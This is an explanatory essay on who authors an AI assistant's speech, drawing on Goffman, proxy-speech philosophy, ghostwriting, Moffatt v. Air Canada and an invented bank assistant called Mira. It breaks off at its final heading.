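# Who is the author when an AI assistant's voice mixes scripted and learned speech?

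## How an assistant's voice is put together

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, by text or by voice, usually under a name and in a recognisable manner. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Alexa and the chat windows on bank and airline websites. Most assistants now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage word by word. People also write some of what an assistant says, such as greetings and warnings that the software shows unchanged. They also write descriptions of the character they want, which guide the model without dictating its exact words.

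Mixing scripted and learned speech makes it harder to say whose words an assistant is using, a question that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. If a bank clerk promises a customer something, the clerk came up with the sentence and the bank may have to honour the promise. If the same promise appears in the bank's chat window, a copywriter at the bank may have written it, a model trained by another company may have generated it, or both may have contributed. Possible authors include the company, the assistant itself and the people who wrote its character, though some would say there is no author. Choosing among these answers requires knowing something about how the sentence was produced.

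### From scripts to generated speech

For most of their history, chatbots used lines that people had written. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built the first one, ELIZA, in 1965. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, ranked them, and returned a scripted response that matched the highest-ranking word. Weizenbaum said that the work took him into "the domain of the playwright". Half a century later, Siri and Alexa still divided the work between software and writers in much the same way. A historian of the arts who interviewed dozens of conversation designers between 2018 and 2022 reported in Post45 that software interpreted the user's speech, but people had written almost every reply word for word. The program might insert a name, the time of day or a sentence from Wikipedia. The writers included poets, playwrights and comedians alongside linguists and cognitive scientists,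 and a typical assignment might be to write a hundred ways for Siri to say hello.

Scripted text is written in advance by a person and delivered unchanged by the system, which allows very fine control. At x.ai, a company whose bots Amy and Andrew arranged meetings by email, two employees with backgrounds in theatre and cognitive science settled the bots' personality and then wrote dialogue to fit it. According to KCUR's *'It Has To Have A Soul'*, Andrew's scripted apology was "I'm sorry" when he had to reschedule a meeting for the second time and "I'm so sorry" the third time. Companies had reason to want that control because systems that composed their own sentences were still erratic. Post45 reported that company lawyers also worried that the public or a court might treat a character like Andrew as a spokesperson on the level of the chief executive.

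University teams could take more risks. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for them, ordinary Alexa users in the United States talked to a randomly chosen student-built bot and then rated it. Stanford's entry, Chirpy Cardinal, mixed handwritten dialogue with sentences from GPT-2, an early language model. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) prints a sample conversation and labels every turn with the module that produced it. A launch module opens with a fixed greeting. Another module asks a handwritten question about the user's plans for the day, and GPT-2 generates the reply to the user's answer. Some turns have two sources. In one, a generated remark about liking the violin is followed directly by a different module's offer to go back to talking about a character from *The Matrix*.

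The Stanford team learned when each method worked. GPT-2 was good at continuing a conversation but poor at starting one, so the bot opened with a scripted question. Most generated conversations failed after a few turns, when the model produced a nonsensical question, so the team kept them short and closed them with handwritten phrases. On each turn, the program generated 20 candidate replies and usually picked one that contained a question. If fewer than a third of them did, it picked a reply without a question and ended the generated stretch. These stretches averaged 2.75 bot utterances. The scripted movie module was reliable but gave the user little control over the conversation. Amelia Hardy, a member of the team, said in Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021) that a bot that generates its replies "might go totally off the rails", while prewritten sentences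 with blanks to fill in sounded rigid.

The next version of Stanford's bot mixed scripted and learned text within single sentences. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes handwritten openings that a model completes. For a user with a personal problem, a person had written "That sounds frustrating. I hope that" and the model added "she feels better soon." The team used such openings especially on sensitive topics, and ended freely generated chat after five turns. *Proto* (Saha, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a rival entry from the University at Buffalo that also combined neural and deterministic generators.

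Even Chirpy Cardinal's opinions had a mixed origin. Paranjape and colleagues collected 900,000 tweets in which people gave a reason for liking or disliking something, approved 1,012 of the reasons by hand, and let the bot offer them as its own. Its reason for liking cats, for example, could have come from a stranger on Twitter and been approved by a Stanford student.

Larger models have since removed the need to stop a conversation after five turns. Assistants' wording, once mostly scripted, now comes mostly from learned generation, in which a model composes it at the moment of use from patterns it acquired in training. Early Alexa had a team of comedy writers who built a database of jokes and responses, including answers to marriage proposals from customers. Amazon's Daniel Rausch, quoted by the Association for Advancing Automation, calls the current service, Alexa+, a "non-deterministic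 system" with over 70 models behind it. The same question can now get a differently worded answer each time.

### Four layers

Two kinds of company usually build an assistant's voice. The developer trains the model, and the operator deploys it in its own product, though one company can do both. The developer's work comes first and starts with training the model on text.

In this stage, known as pre-training, the model processes books, news articles, code and forum threads, and the developer adjusts it until it predicts well what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modelling the characters in it. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference, while David secretly wants the job himself. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what he is prepared to do about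 it. On their account, a model learns in this way to simulate many characters, real and fictional. The people who wrote the text mostly wrote for other readers, with no assistant in mind. The developer chooses the training text and, as the anthropologist Gershon (2023) points out in *Bullshit Genres*, often keeps its contents secret as intellectual property.

Traces of those human writers turn up in finished assistants. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, attribute such lines to the human characters in the training text. They infer this from how odd the lines are, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's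 behaviour their account covers. Still, an instruction to be helpful seems unlikely to have produced the claim about the blazer.

Pre-training leaves a model that can continue text in almost any voice. The developer then narrows this range in post-training, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the replies it prefers more likely. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers, describes the user of the resulting model as "talking not to the AI itself but to a character". Character training is the part of post-training that gives the model a personality and values that appear without instructions. It often starts from a character document, a long description of the character the developer wants, such as the constitution Anthropic has published for Claude.

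Developers do not disclose the whole procedure. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the best view of who writes what. It describes an open version of the procedure, used to give three small models 11 personas, including a humorous one, a loving one and a malicious one. People did a small share of the writing. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", and several sample prompts for each statement. A language model then expanded the prompts into a longer list.

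Models did the rest of the writing. A teacher model received the statements as instructions and answered the prompts in character, while the model in training answered the same prompts without instructions. Training then made the second model more likely to answer like the teacher and less likely to answer as it had without instructions. Now partly in character, it wrote 10,000 replies to prompts that asked it to reflect on its character, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides, as further training material. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia-style biography, and a Llama model with the "nonchalant" persona responded by expanding its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listing eight principles that guided it.

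So people did not write most of the text that formed these characters, but the ten statements still influenced them strongly. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model expressed them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before character training to 0.87 after it, so the models had converged on similar characters. These characters also resisted attempts to break them better than characters based on instructions alone. The experiment used models far smaller than commercial ones, and a large developer may well use more human writing.

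The operator usually writes the persona instructions, which tell the model what character to speak as. They are normally in a system prompt that the model receives before the user's messages. Gershon gives the simplest cases: "You are a helpful assistant", or "You are Voldemort". Instructions can also be used to make a voice less personal. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) sets out seven rules for a configuration file that are meant to strip a software tool's voice of personality. The tool should write "Reading the file." instead of "Let me read the file." and leave out "Unfortunately" when a test fails. The rules make some wordings more likely and others less likely, but they don't guarantee that the model will comply. Unlike an operator who writes a script, one who writes instructions therefore can't be sure what the customer will read.

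The last layer consists of fixed lines around the model's output, such as a greeting before the conversation, a warning under each reply, or a notice that the chat has ended. Staff at the operator or developer write these lines, and ordinary software inserts them without involving the model. Chirpy Cardinal's opening, "Hi, this is an Alexa Prize Socialbot", was one such line. The older Siri and Alexa spoke almost entirely in fixed lines.

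### Three senses of "author"

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) distinguishes three roles that the word "speaker" combines. The animator, or "the talking machine", physically produces the utterance. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the party whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. In everyday talk one person fills all three roles. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, illustrate the exception with a press secretary who reads out a statement. The press secretary is the animator, a speechwriter may be the author, and the head of state is the principal.

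An assistant strains this scheme in two places. Goffman's author picks both the sentiment and the words, and with persona instructions those jobs can fall to different parties, since the operator asks for warmth and the model finds the warm sentence. His principal, meanwhile, is at once someone whose beliefs the words tell and someone whom the words commit. These usually go together, but a ministry can issue a statement that nobody in the building believes and still have to stand by it. (Speech by one party that counts as another's, by law or convention, goes by the name of proxy speech.)

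Writers who apply Goffman's scheme disagree about which role carries responsibility. Goodwin and Goodwin define the principal as the party who is socially responsible for what is said. *ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (Larsen, 2024), a Danish article that applies Goffman's roles to ChatGPT, makes the author responsible for the content and its expression, and treats the principal as the party whose attitudes and intentions the words convey.

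It is safer to separate three senses of "author": whoever composed the wording, whoever holds the view it expresses, and whoever must answer for the words if they turn out to be false or harmful. A person who writes and signs a letter to a newspaper is the author in all three senses, which is why the differences seldom show. An assistant is more like an animated cartoon character, a comparison Gershon suggests. Script writers, voice artists, inkers and colourists all contribute to the character, but the audience meets a single figure.

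### The case of Mira

In an invented example that combines these layers, a bank offers its customers an assistant called Mira. The bank is the operator, and another company developed the model Mira runs on. Real products also work this way. Amazon, for example, routes some Alexa+ requests to Anthropic's Claude while keeping Alexa's own personality. The bank's persona instructions describe Mira as friendly and always straight with customers. A customer who has just taken out a loan asks whether they can back out, and Mira answers, "I'll always be straight with you. Yes, you can cancel the loan within 30 days without a fee." The line "Mira can make mistakes" appears below the answer.

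"I'll always be straight with you" belongs to the persona-instruction layer. The bank asked for that quality in nearly those words, but the model wrote the sentence and placed it here as a first-person promise.

"Yes, you can cancel the loan within 30 days without a fee" is false, and it appears in no document, including the bank's instructions, its loan terms and the developer's character document. The model composed it from patterns in the layer of learning from text, where cancellation periods and waived fees are common. Character training may have contributed the obliging "Yes", but it supplied no fact about the loan.

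"Mira can make mistakes" is a fixed line. A bank employee wrote it before the customer asked about the loan, and the software prints it under every answer, whether the answer is true or false.

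## The company speaks through the assistant

A customer who cancels the loan after reading Mira's answer and then finds a fee on the statement will complain to the bank. The bank put Mira on its website to answer questions about loans, and it saves on staff when customers ask Mira instead of a clerk. Few customers could name the company that trained the model. So the bank is the obvious candidate for the speaker, even though none of its employees wrote the sentence about the 30 days.

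The argument that the bank is the speaker relies on the fact that people and organisations have long spoken through press secretaries, lawyers and ghostwriters, and have had to stand by what was said or written for them. If a machine can fill the same role, the bank can be the speaker without having composed the words.

### Nickel's speaking machines

The philosopher Philip Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, made this argument almost ten years before ChatGPT appeared. The programs he had in mind were modest. One gave driving directions, and another gave doctors a morning update on an infant in intensive care. He asked whether such a program only carries messages, as a telephone or a printed book does, or whether it can be a source of them. He coined the term "speech actant" for any original source of a message, human or not, and set five conditions for being one:

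1. The entity causes both the content of the message and its force (whether it is a question, say, or a warning) through its own work of inference and wording.
2. It delivers the message actively, by uttering it.
3. It is usually sensitive to the standards that apply to the message in its context, such as relevance.
4. If it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to the truth, and to its own related representations and behaviour.
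5. The message could in principle be insincere, in the sense that it departs by design from the norms of assertion.

The fifth condition answers a doubt raised by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams thought a machine prints whatever its inner state determines, so a wrong output is a breakdown and never a lie. He also thought that something that can't lie can't really assert anything. Nickel replies by imagining a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to send drivers past its shops. The system is supposed to state the fastest route, but its designers have made it misstate the route on purpose. Nickel counts that as a kind of insincerity.

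Whether a machine can originate a message depends mostly on the first condition. A thermometer fails it, because a designer who knows the temperature also knows what the thermometer will show. Translation software fails too, in Nickel's view, because it passes on somebody else's message. Google Maps does much better, because it can produce directions that perhaps no one had ever thought of, such as a route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk with a roundabout near step 110. The directions depend on a vast map database, an algorithm and rules for forming sentences, and Nickel concludes that no engineer is their direct cause. He adds that originality comes in degrees, with no obvious threshold at which a machine becomes an author.

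Mira's answer about the loan is more original than anything those programs produced, but it does worse on the fourth condition. A navigation system takes its directions from a map, whereas Mira's model generated a cancellation period that had no basis in the bank's loan terms. Nickel only requires that a speaker *usually* respond to evidence, so one false answer doesn't disqualify Mira, though an assistant that guessed every time would fail. But it would be odd if a bank were responsible for what a fairly reliable assistant said and not for what a hopeless one said, so the bank's responsibility can't come from the assistant's abilities alone.

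Nickel looks for the author in the relation between the machine and whoever deploys it. A program can easily produce the forms of promising or warning. It can even hint, as when a message after a cancer test opens with "We are sorry to deliver bad news" and never mentions cancer. But a promise needs somebody who can be held to it, and Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer to one. He therefore splits the author's role. In this arrangement, called proxy speech, the machine supplies the content and form, and a person or company takes ultimate responsibility for the words' force as a promise or warning.

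His example is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour without knowing the brands or the price. Lisa settles those details in the shop, but anyone who wants to know why the family bought whole wheat flour still has to ask Bart.

Nickel allows that, without a rule or convention that assigns responsibility, nobody may be responsible for a talking machine's words. He doesn't claim that the company secretly meant them, but he wants such a rule because a company could otherwise use its machine "to muddy the waters".

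### Speaking through officials and robots

Nickel describes existing systems as speech actants to a limited extent in one place and to a substantial degree in another. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, object that asserting and promising don't come in degrees. They want to specify when a machine's output is an assertion or a warning on someone else's behalf, and they begin with three ways people already speak by means other than their own voices.

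A speech act can be recorded. When someone writes "Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania" on a sheet of paper, the writer makes the assertion and the sheet only records it. An assistant's fixed lines work the same way. "Mira can make mistakes" is the bank's statement, which the software plays back.

A person or group can also perform a speech act through a proxy. When a councillor announces that the City Council approves the money for a new bus station, the approval is the Council's, and she may have voted against it herself.

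Finally, a speech act can be conditional, which can commit a speaker to a statement they never made. Suppose someone asserted in October 2020 that if Biden won the election, he would tackle the pandemic. Once Biden won, that person was committed to the claim that he would tackle it, even though they had never asserted it outright.

Green and Michel combine the last two ideas in a tax office example. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000, before anyone has written to that person. An official in Missouri writes to a taxpayer who has paid $1,234, saying that the correct amount was $1,432 and that $198 is still due. Many philosophers, following Paul Grice, think that a speaker must intend the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention. Green and Michel drop this requirement for the official and require only that the state has authorised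 the letter and that the letter stays within what the state is already committed to.

Green and Michel then replace the official with two imagined machines. Traffic I writes to a driver its cameras caught speeding and demands 50 euros. It conveys information in words, but they doubt that it asserts anything, because it has no representation of what it is trying to achieve. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine. They argue that the best explanation of this behaviour would credit RobotCop with beliefs and objectives, so its warnings would be real speech acts performed for the police. They don't extend the argument to apologies, since a sincere apology needs felt regret.

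A chat assistant falls somewhere between the two machines, and philosophers disagree about whether it has objectives. The bank's position hardly depends on whether it does, just as a driver who gets a letter from Traffic I owes the municipality 50 euros whether or not the machine has asserted anything.

More depends on what it means for a proxy to stay within its principal's commitments. The bank's loan terms don't allow free cancellation within 30 days, so Mira's sentence goes beyond the bank's commitments. Read strictly, the account would cover Mira's correct answers but not the false one, the only one anybody is likely to dispute. But Green and Michel also say that a tax official who manipulates the figures has lied on Missouri's behalf, and Missouri was never committed to demanding a false amount. For that to make sense, the official's remit must be a subject, such as tax balances, and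 not just the true statements about it. Mira's remit would then be the bank's loans, and it would include the false sentence.

### Ghostwriting

In ghostwriting, the named speaker adopts another person's text and answers for it as if they had written it, while the writer is paid and usually gets no public credit. A reference article from EBSCO describes speechwriters as the public-speaking equivalent of ghostwriters. A minister who reads out a false statistic can't pass the blame to the speechwriter, and a celebrity whose memoir libels a former manager can't avoid responsibility by saying a ghostwriter wrote it.

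Ghostwriting causes little trouble when the text is meant to convey the named person's views. Sarada Peri, who wrote speeches for Barack Obama, said on Civics 101's *Who Writes the President's Speeches?* that she cared less about how a person speaks than about how they think. She could prepare by reading every word he had said in public, including on talk shows. An audience that knows about speechwriters loses nothing if she, rather than Obama, wrote a good phrase.

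Putting one person's name on another's work causes a great deal of trouble when readers assume that the named person did it. In medical ghostwriting, a drug company pays a firm to draft an article about its product and then finds an academic to sign it. Doctors trust the article because they assume that the academic weighed the data. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors therefore reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to the research, helped to draft or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it. An academic who only signs doesn't qualify, and the committee says a chatbot doesn't either, because it can't be responsible for the work. Universities similarly ban bought essays because a grade is supposed to certify what the student can do.

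A bank's answer about a fee resembles both the speech and the medical article, because the customer doesn't care who phrased it but assumes the bank has some basis for it. If the bank adopts the answer without any check, the customer can hold the bank responsible for an error but had no good reason to believe the answer. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn of the opposite mistake, holding individuals responsible for claims they never asserted.

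The comparison with an assistant can be made in two ways. In one, the model ghostwrites for the company. The bank is responsible for everything the assistant says under its name, whether a copywriter or the model wrote it, just as a president is equally responsible for the lines he wrote and the lines his staff wrote. Nobody owes the model any credit.

In the other version, copywriters and prompt writers ghostwrite for a character, and their words appear under Mira's name. By the usual rule Mira would have to answer for those words, but Mira can't refund a fee and never decided to adopt them. Publishers have long used this arrangement. The Stratemeyer Syndicate gave hired writers plot outlines for the Nancy Drew novels and published the results under the name Carolyn Keene. Keene didn't exist and couldn't be sued, so complaints about the books had to go to the people behind the name.

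If Mira is a house name of this kind, the bank again has to answer for what appears under it. The difference is that human writers stand behind the character, and they may have a claim to credit that a model lacks. But the comparison fits only the parts of Mira that people wrote. No employee wrote the sentence about the 30 days, so the model has to be its ghostwriter.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2013 Nickel imagined an airline whose ticket-selling program had missed a recent price rise. He wrote that the airline might argue the program's agreements didn't bind it because they didn't reflect the airline's intentions. About ten years later, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, heard a dispute much like this. That case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is now the standard example of a company being held responsible for what its chatbot says.

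Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $1,630.36 in all, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

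Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his summary of the argument, although people often quote it as the airline's own. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

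The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. Air Canada had pointed to the correct information on the linked page, but he saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference of $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

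Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision leaves open whether an employee wrote the sentence about the 90 days or a model composed it. Rivers didn't need to know, which is an advantage of treating the company as the speaker, because a customer can't see how a sentence was made and shouldn't have to prove it. The award equaled what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot had been right.

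The decision is a limited precedent, however, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts. It rests on the company's failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Rivers also treated the chatbot as a web page rather than a proxy speaker.

After a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, Schneier and Sanders (2026) defended a stronger principle in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*: the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors. If it could avoid that liability by using AI instead, it would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software. Schneier and Sanders accept that this principle may make some products unprofitable.

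### Words that nobody approved

A ghostwritten text differs from Mira's answer in that the person who puts their name to it normally sees it first. In Pro Rhetoric's *No, I Don’t Write Speeches*, a speechwriter recalls helping a woman called Cristie with a three-minute memorial talk. She immediately cut several phrases she found too purple and rehearsed what was left.

A person can still approve the words when a language model drafts them. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained on seven months of messages from the lead author, who has a speech impairment and types what he wants to say. For three months he used an app that offered him the model's suggestions, and he could accept or reject each one. Nobody at the bank had that choice with Mira's sentence, which the customer was the first person to read, so it is hard to see how the bank could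 have adopted it.

One reply is that a principal can authorize a whole class of statements in advance. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, points out that the principal may be asleep, unconscious or dead when the spokesperson speaks, because the authority comes from the earlier arrangement. Sometimes the spokesperson gets an exact text, as when Kevin Lewis delivered Obama's 2017 denial that he had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. Often the spokesperson explains the principal's position in their own words. Ludwig compares this second kind of spokesperson to a ghostwriter.

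When a principal gives a speaker leeway, it is committed to the gist of what the speaker says but not to the wording. Asked in 2015 how the United States would defeat the terrorist group ISIS, the State Department's Marie Harf began, "Well, I think there's a few stages here." According to Ludwig, the administration asserted that it had a plan in several stages, but asserted nothing about what Harf thought. A shop gives its staff similar leeway when it lets them answer questions about prices and returns, and the bank can likewise authorise answers about its loans without reading each one.

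The reply creates a problem, because Ludwig also lets a principal disavow whatever exceeds the authority it gave. In 2017 nobody took the Trump administration to be committed to its spokesman Sean Spicer's claim that Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons. The bank could likewise say that it never authorised false answers about fees. If that were enough, authority given in advance would bind companies only to correct answers. Schneier and Sanders object to letting companies honour statements when convenient and disavow them otherwise.

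Whether a disavowal is fair depends partly on what the hearer could have known. Reporters could tell that Spicer's remark about Hitler wasn't government policy. A bank customer who asks about cancellation fees in the place where the bank answers such questions has no way to tell that the answer goes beyond what the bank privately allows. For human staff, the law of agency deals with this problem through the doctrine of apparent authority. A business that lets an employee appear entitled to make a deal must honour it towards outsiders who reasonably relied on that appearance, whatever it had told the employee in private. Rivers's reasoning in Moffatt's case was similar, though he didn't use the doctrine.

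If a customer coaxed Mira into offering a house for one pound, the bank could still disavow the offer, since no reasonable person would take it as meant. Timing also matters. Ludwig suggests that when a principal knows what its spokesperson has said and stays silent, people may often take the silence as endorsement. Air Canada spoke up only after Moffatt had bought the tickets and flown.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, raises a more basic problem for the proxy view. He argues that a proxy must be an agent, able to accept the role and to act intentionally within it. A man whose dog bites a neighbour has to pay, but the dog wasn't acting as his proxy. Garcia-Godinez says the man is responsible as an owner, not as an author. If Mira isn't an agent, the bank likewise has to compensate the customer, but it didn't tell the customer anything. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act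 Responsibility Gaps*, also doubts that a proxy's owner can fill the responsibility gap, because conversational commitments hold between particular speakers.

Nickel has looser requirements for a proxy, and an eight-year-old buying flour meets them. Still, the dog example shows that the argument that the company must answer for the assistant's words is much stronger than the argument that the company said them.

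### The bank and the developer

Mira's fixed line is a recorded statement by the bank, so the company view needs no theory of proxies for it.

"I'll always be straight with you" is closer to Harf's answer. The bank asked for this quality in its persona instructions, so it approved the gist of the sentence, even though the model generated the wording. The customer can fairly take the sentence as the bank's commitment to deal honestly, but not as a report of anyone's private resolve, despite the "I".

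The sentence about the 30 days was the one the bank would least have wanted, but it is the kind of answer the bank set Mira up to give. A customer who cancels on day 20 because of it and has to pay a fee has a claim much like Moffatt's. The warning under the answer may affect how much the customer could reasonably rely on Mira, but the bank is still the speaker.

The only other company that might be the speaker is the developer, which trained the model that composed the sentence. A US Supreme Court case about investment funds is a useful comparison. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011), an adviser called Janus Capital Management had helped write prospectuses for a legally separate fund. The prospectuses suggested that the fund would discourage a trading practice which, according to New York's attorney general, the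 adviser's parent company had secretly allowed. Shareholders of the parent company sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the adviser hadn't "made" the statements, because a statement is made only by the party with "ultimate authority" over it, including whether and how to communicate it.

The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, reasoning that the person who delivers a speech has complete control over its content, as SCOTUSblog's *Who “makes” statements under the federal securities laws?* reports. By that reasoning, the developer resembles the speechwriter and the bank resembles the speaker. The comparison is imperfect because the bank doesn't control each sentence as a politician controls a speech. But it does control whether Mira exists, which subjects Mira may discuss, and whether questions about fees get a generated answer or a fixed text that its staff have checked.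 The bank could have used the fixed text for a question with one correct answer.

The four dissenting judges thought that several parties can make a statement together. Even on that view, the developer wouldn't clearly count as a maker of the assistant's statements. The dissenters stressed how close Janus was to the fund, since it ran the fund's daily business and drafted its prospectuses. A model developer, by contrast, has usually never seen the bank's loan terms. The Court was also interpreting the word "make" in one rule against securities fraud, so its decision is an analogy and doesn't settle what a bank's customer can claim.

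A developer that offers an assistant to the public under its own name is also the operator, so the arguments that apply to the bank apply to the developer too. An operator can't speak for its developer without permission, since Garcia-Godinez notes that a principal can authorise only what it has the power to do itself. If Mira had told the customer that the developer guaranteed the answer, the developer wouldn't be bound, because only the bank's assistant had given the guarantee. The developer might still have to compensate the bank if the model was worse than their contract promised, but it would be paying for a faulty product, not for telling a customer that cancellation was free.

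## The assistant itself is the speaker

People who hold that the assistant itself is the speaker take seriously the way customers address it. A customer who finds the fee on the statement may go back to the chat and type, "You told me it was free." The customer means Mira, the other party to the conversation, even if the customer knows that only the bank can return the money.

The simplest version of the view that the assistant is the speaker is the "output-only" position described in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which holds that whatever generates speech speaks. On this position Mira is a speaker, but so is Traffic I, the imagined machine that writes to speeding drivers. The position also doesn't settle who has to stand by the words. A stronger case needs to show that an assistant takes on some of the obligations that come with speaking.

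### Commitments to a particular hearer

The philosopher Guido Löhr makes that case in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. He starts with the obligations that speaking creates between two people. A woman who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes that friend a true statement and a good reason for making it. If she was wrong, the friend can expect an apology or an excuse from her, but the rest of the community normally can't. Similarly, if she promises to mow a neighbour's lawn, only the neighbour can hold her to it. Philosophers call such obligations directed. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash is different, because the driver answers to society at large as well as to the victim.

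Löhr then argues that people can't make sense of a conversation with a capable chatbot without assuming obligations of this kind. In one of his examples, Alexa gives the wrong starting time for a film, apologises when the user complains, and promises to be more careful. The only words we have for what Alexa did are "stated", "apologised" and "promised", and each normally implies that somebody is committed to something. Users also have a practical reason to want commitments, because much of a conversation consists of challenging statements and giving reasons for them, which makes little sense if nobody has to stand by what they said.

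The third step is that the company doesn't take on all these commitments. Löhr imagines an Alexa 2.0 that runs the kitchen, keeps its owner company and adapts to the owner over about a year. Its manual warns that it will make mistakes while it learns. He concedes a good deal to the proxy view. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, and Amazon must also answer for racist remarks and for a device that never improves. But suppose the owner asks Alexa to turn on the oven at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon sold a device that learns by making errors, and its technician finds nothing wrong. Or suppose Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program works, but it can't say why Alexa failed. Löhr thinks the owner has a complaint about a broken promise but shouldn't direct it to Amazon.

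He calls this a speech act responsibility gap. The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Matthias (2004), who described an office lift that learns from traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and loses money, but the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn. Some critics reply that this is an accident, and that nobody has to be responsible for an accident. Löhr thinks this reply fails for speech. The lift kept the executive waiting whether or not anyone was to blame, but it is hard to see how something could be a promise if it binds nobody.

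So either chatbots don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do, or we have to widen our notion of responsibility so that a chatbot can bear some of it. Löhr finds the second option more attractive.

### Replies from the proxy side

A defender of proxy speech can accept that statements create directed obligations without treating this as evidence that the machine is the speaker, because organisations have directed obligations too. Air Canada owed its duty of care to Moffatt, who had asked about the fare, and no other passenger could have claimed the money. So the fact that Mira misled one particular customer is just as easy to explain if the bank is the speaker.

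The point about vocabulary is also weaker than it looks, because drivers say that the navigation system "told" them to turn left without concluding that it owes them anything. Löhr could answer that chatbot users, unlike drivers, ask for reasons and get them. That difference is real, but it shows that people treat the chatbot as committed, which isn't enough to make it committed.

The Alexa 2.0 cases depend heavily on the device changing after its owner has bought it. Mira's model doesn't learn from the customer's questions, and the bank could have tested it on cancellation fees before launch. Even when a device does learn, a warning in the manual only limits what the company has promised, and the company, not the machine, is still bound by the rest. Being unable to explain a failure doesn't free the company from responsibility either. A shop still owes a buyer an apology when it doesn't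 know why a clerk forgot the order.

In Löhr's most persuasive example, Alexa says the sun is shining when it isn't. Complaining to Amazon would be silly, just as it would be silly to write to a hotel chain because a receptionist got the weather wrong. But the receptionist can sincerely apologize. With Alexa, there is no such person between the user and Amazon, and the proxy view offers no substitute.

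Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, offer a test for whether the machine itself could be the speaker. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people who interact with it can sanction it. A model that has only been pre-trained fails the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness may meet the first but fails the second. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they divide sanctioning into three parts: hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They apply the test to two chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. People can rate such a system's answers poorly and feed the ratings back to it, but Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which this is bad for the system, because it has no interests.

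On this view, Mira asserts nothing, though somebody can still use Mira to make an assertion by proxy. Even a swindler who is leaving town and doesn't care about his reputation meets the requirement, because he can still be sanctioned, so he can assert and lie. The claim about interests is more doubtful. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AI systems have conscious experiences or moral status. If they do, Butlin and Viebahn's third condition might be met one day. We would then need to know what has the interests, and whether it also made the statement.

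### The persona selection model

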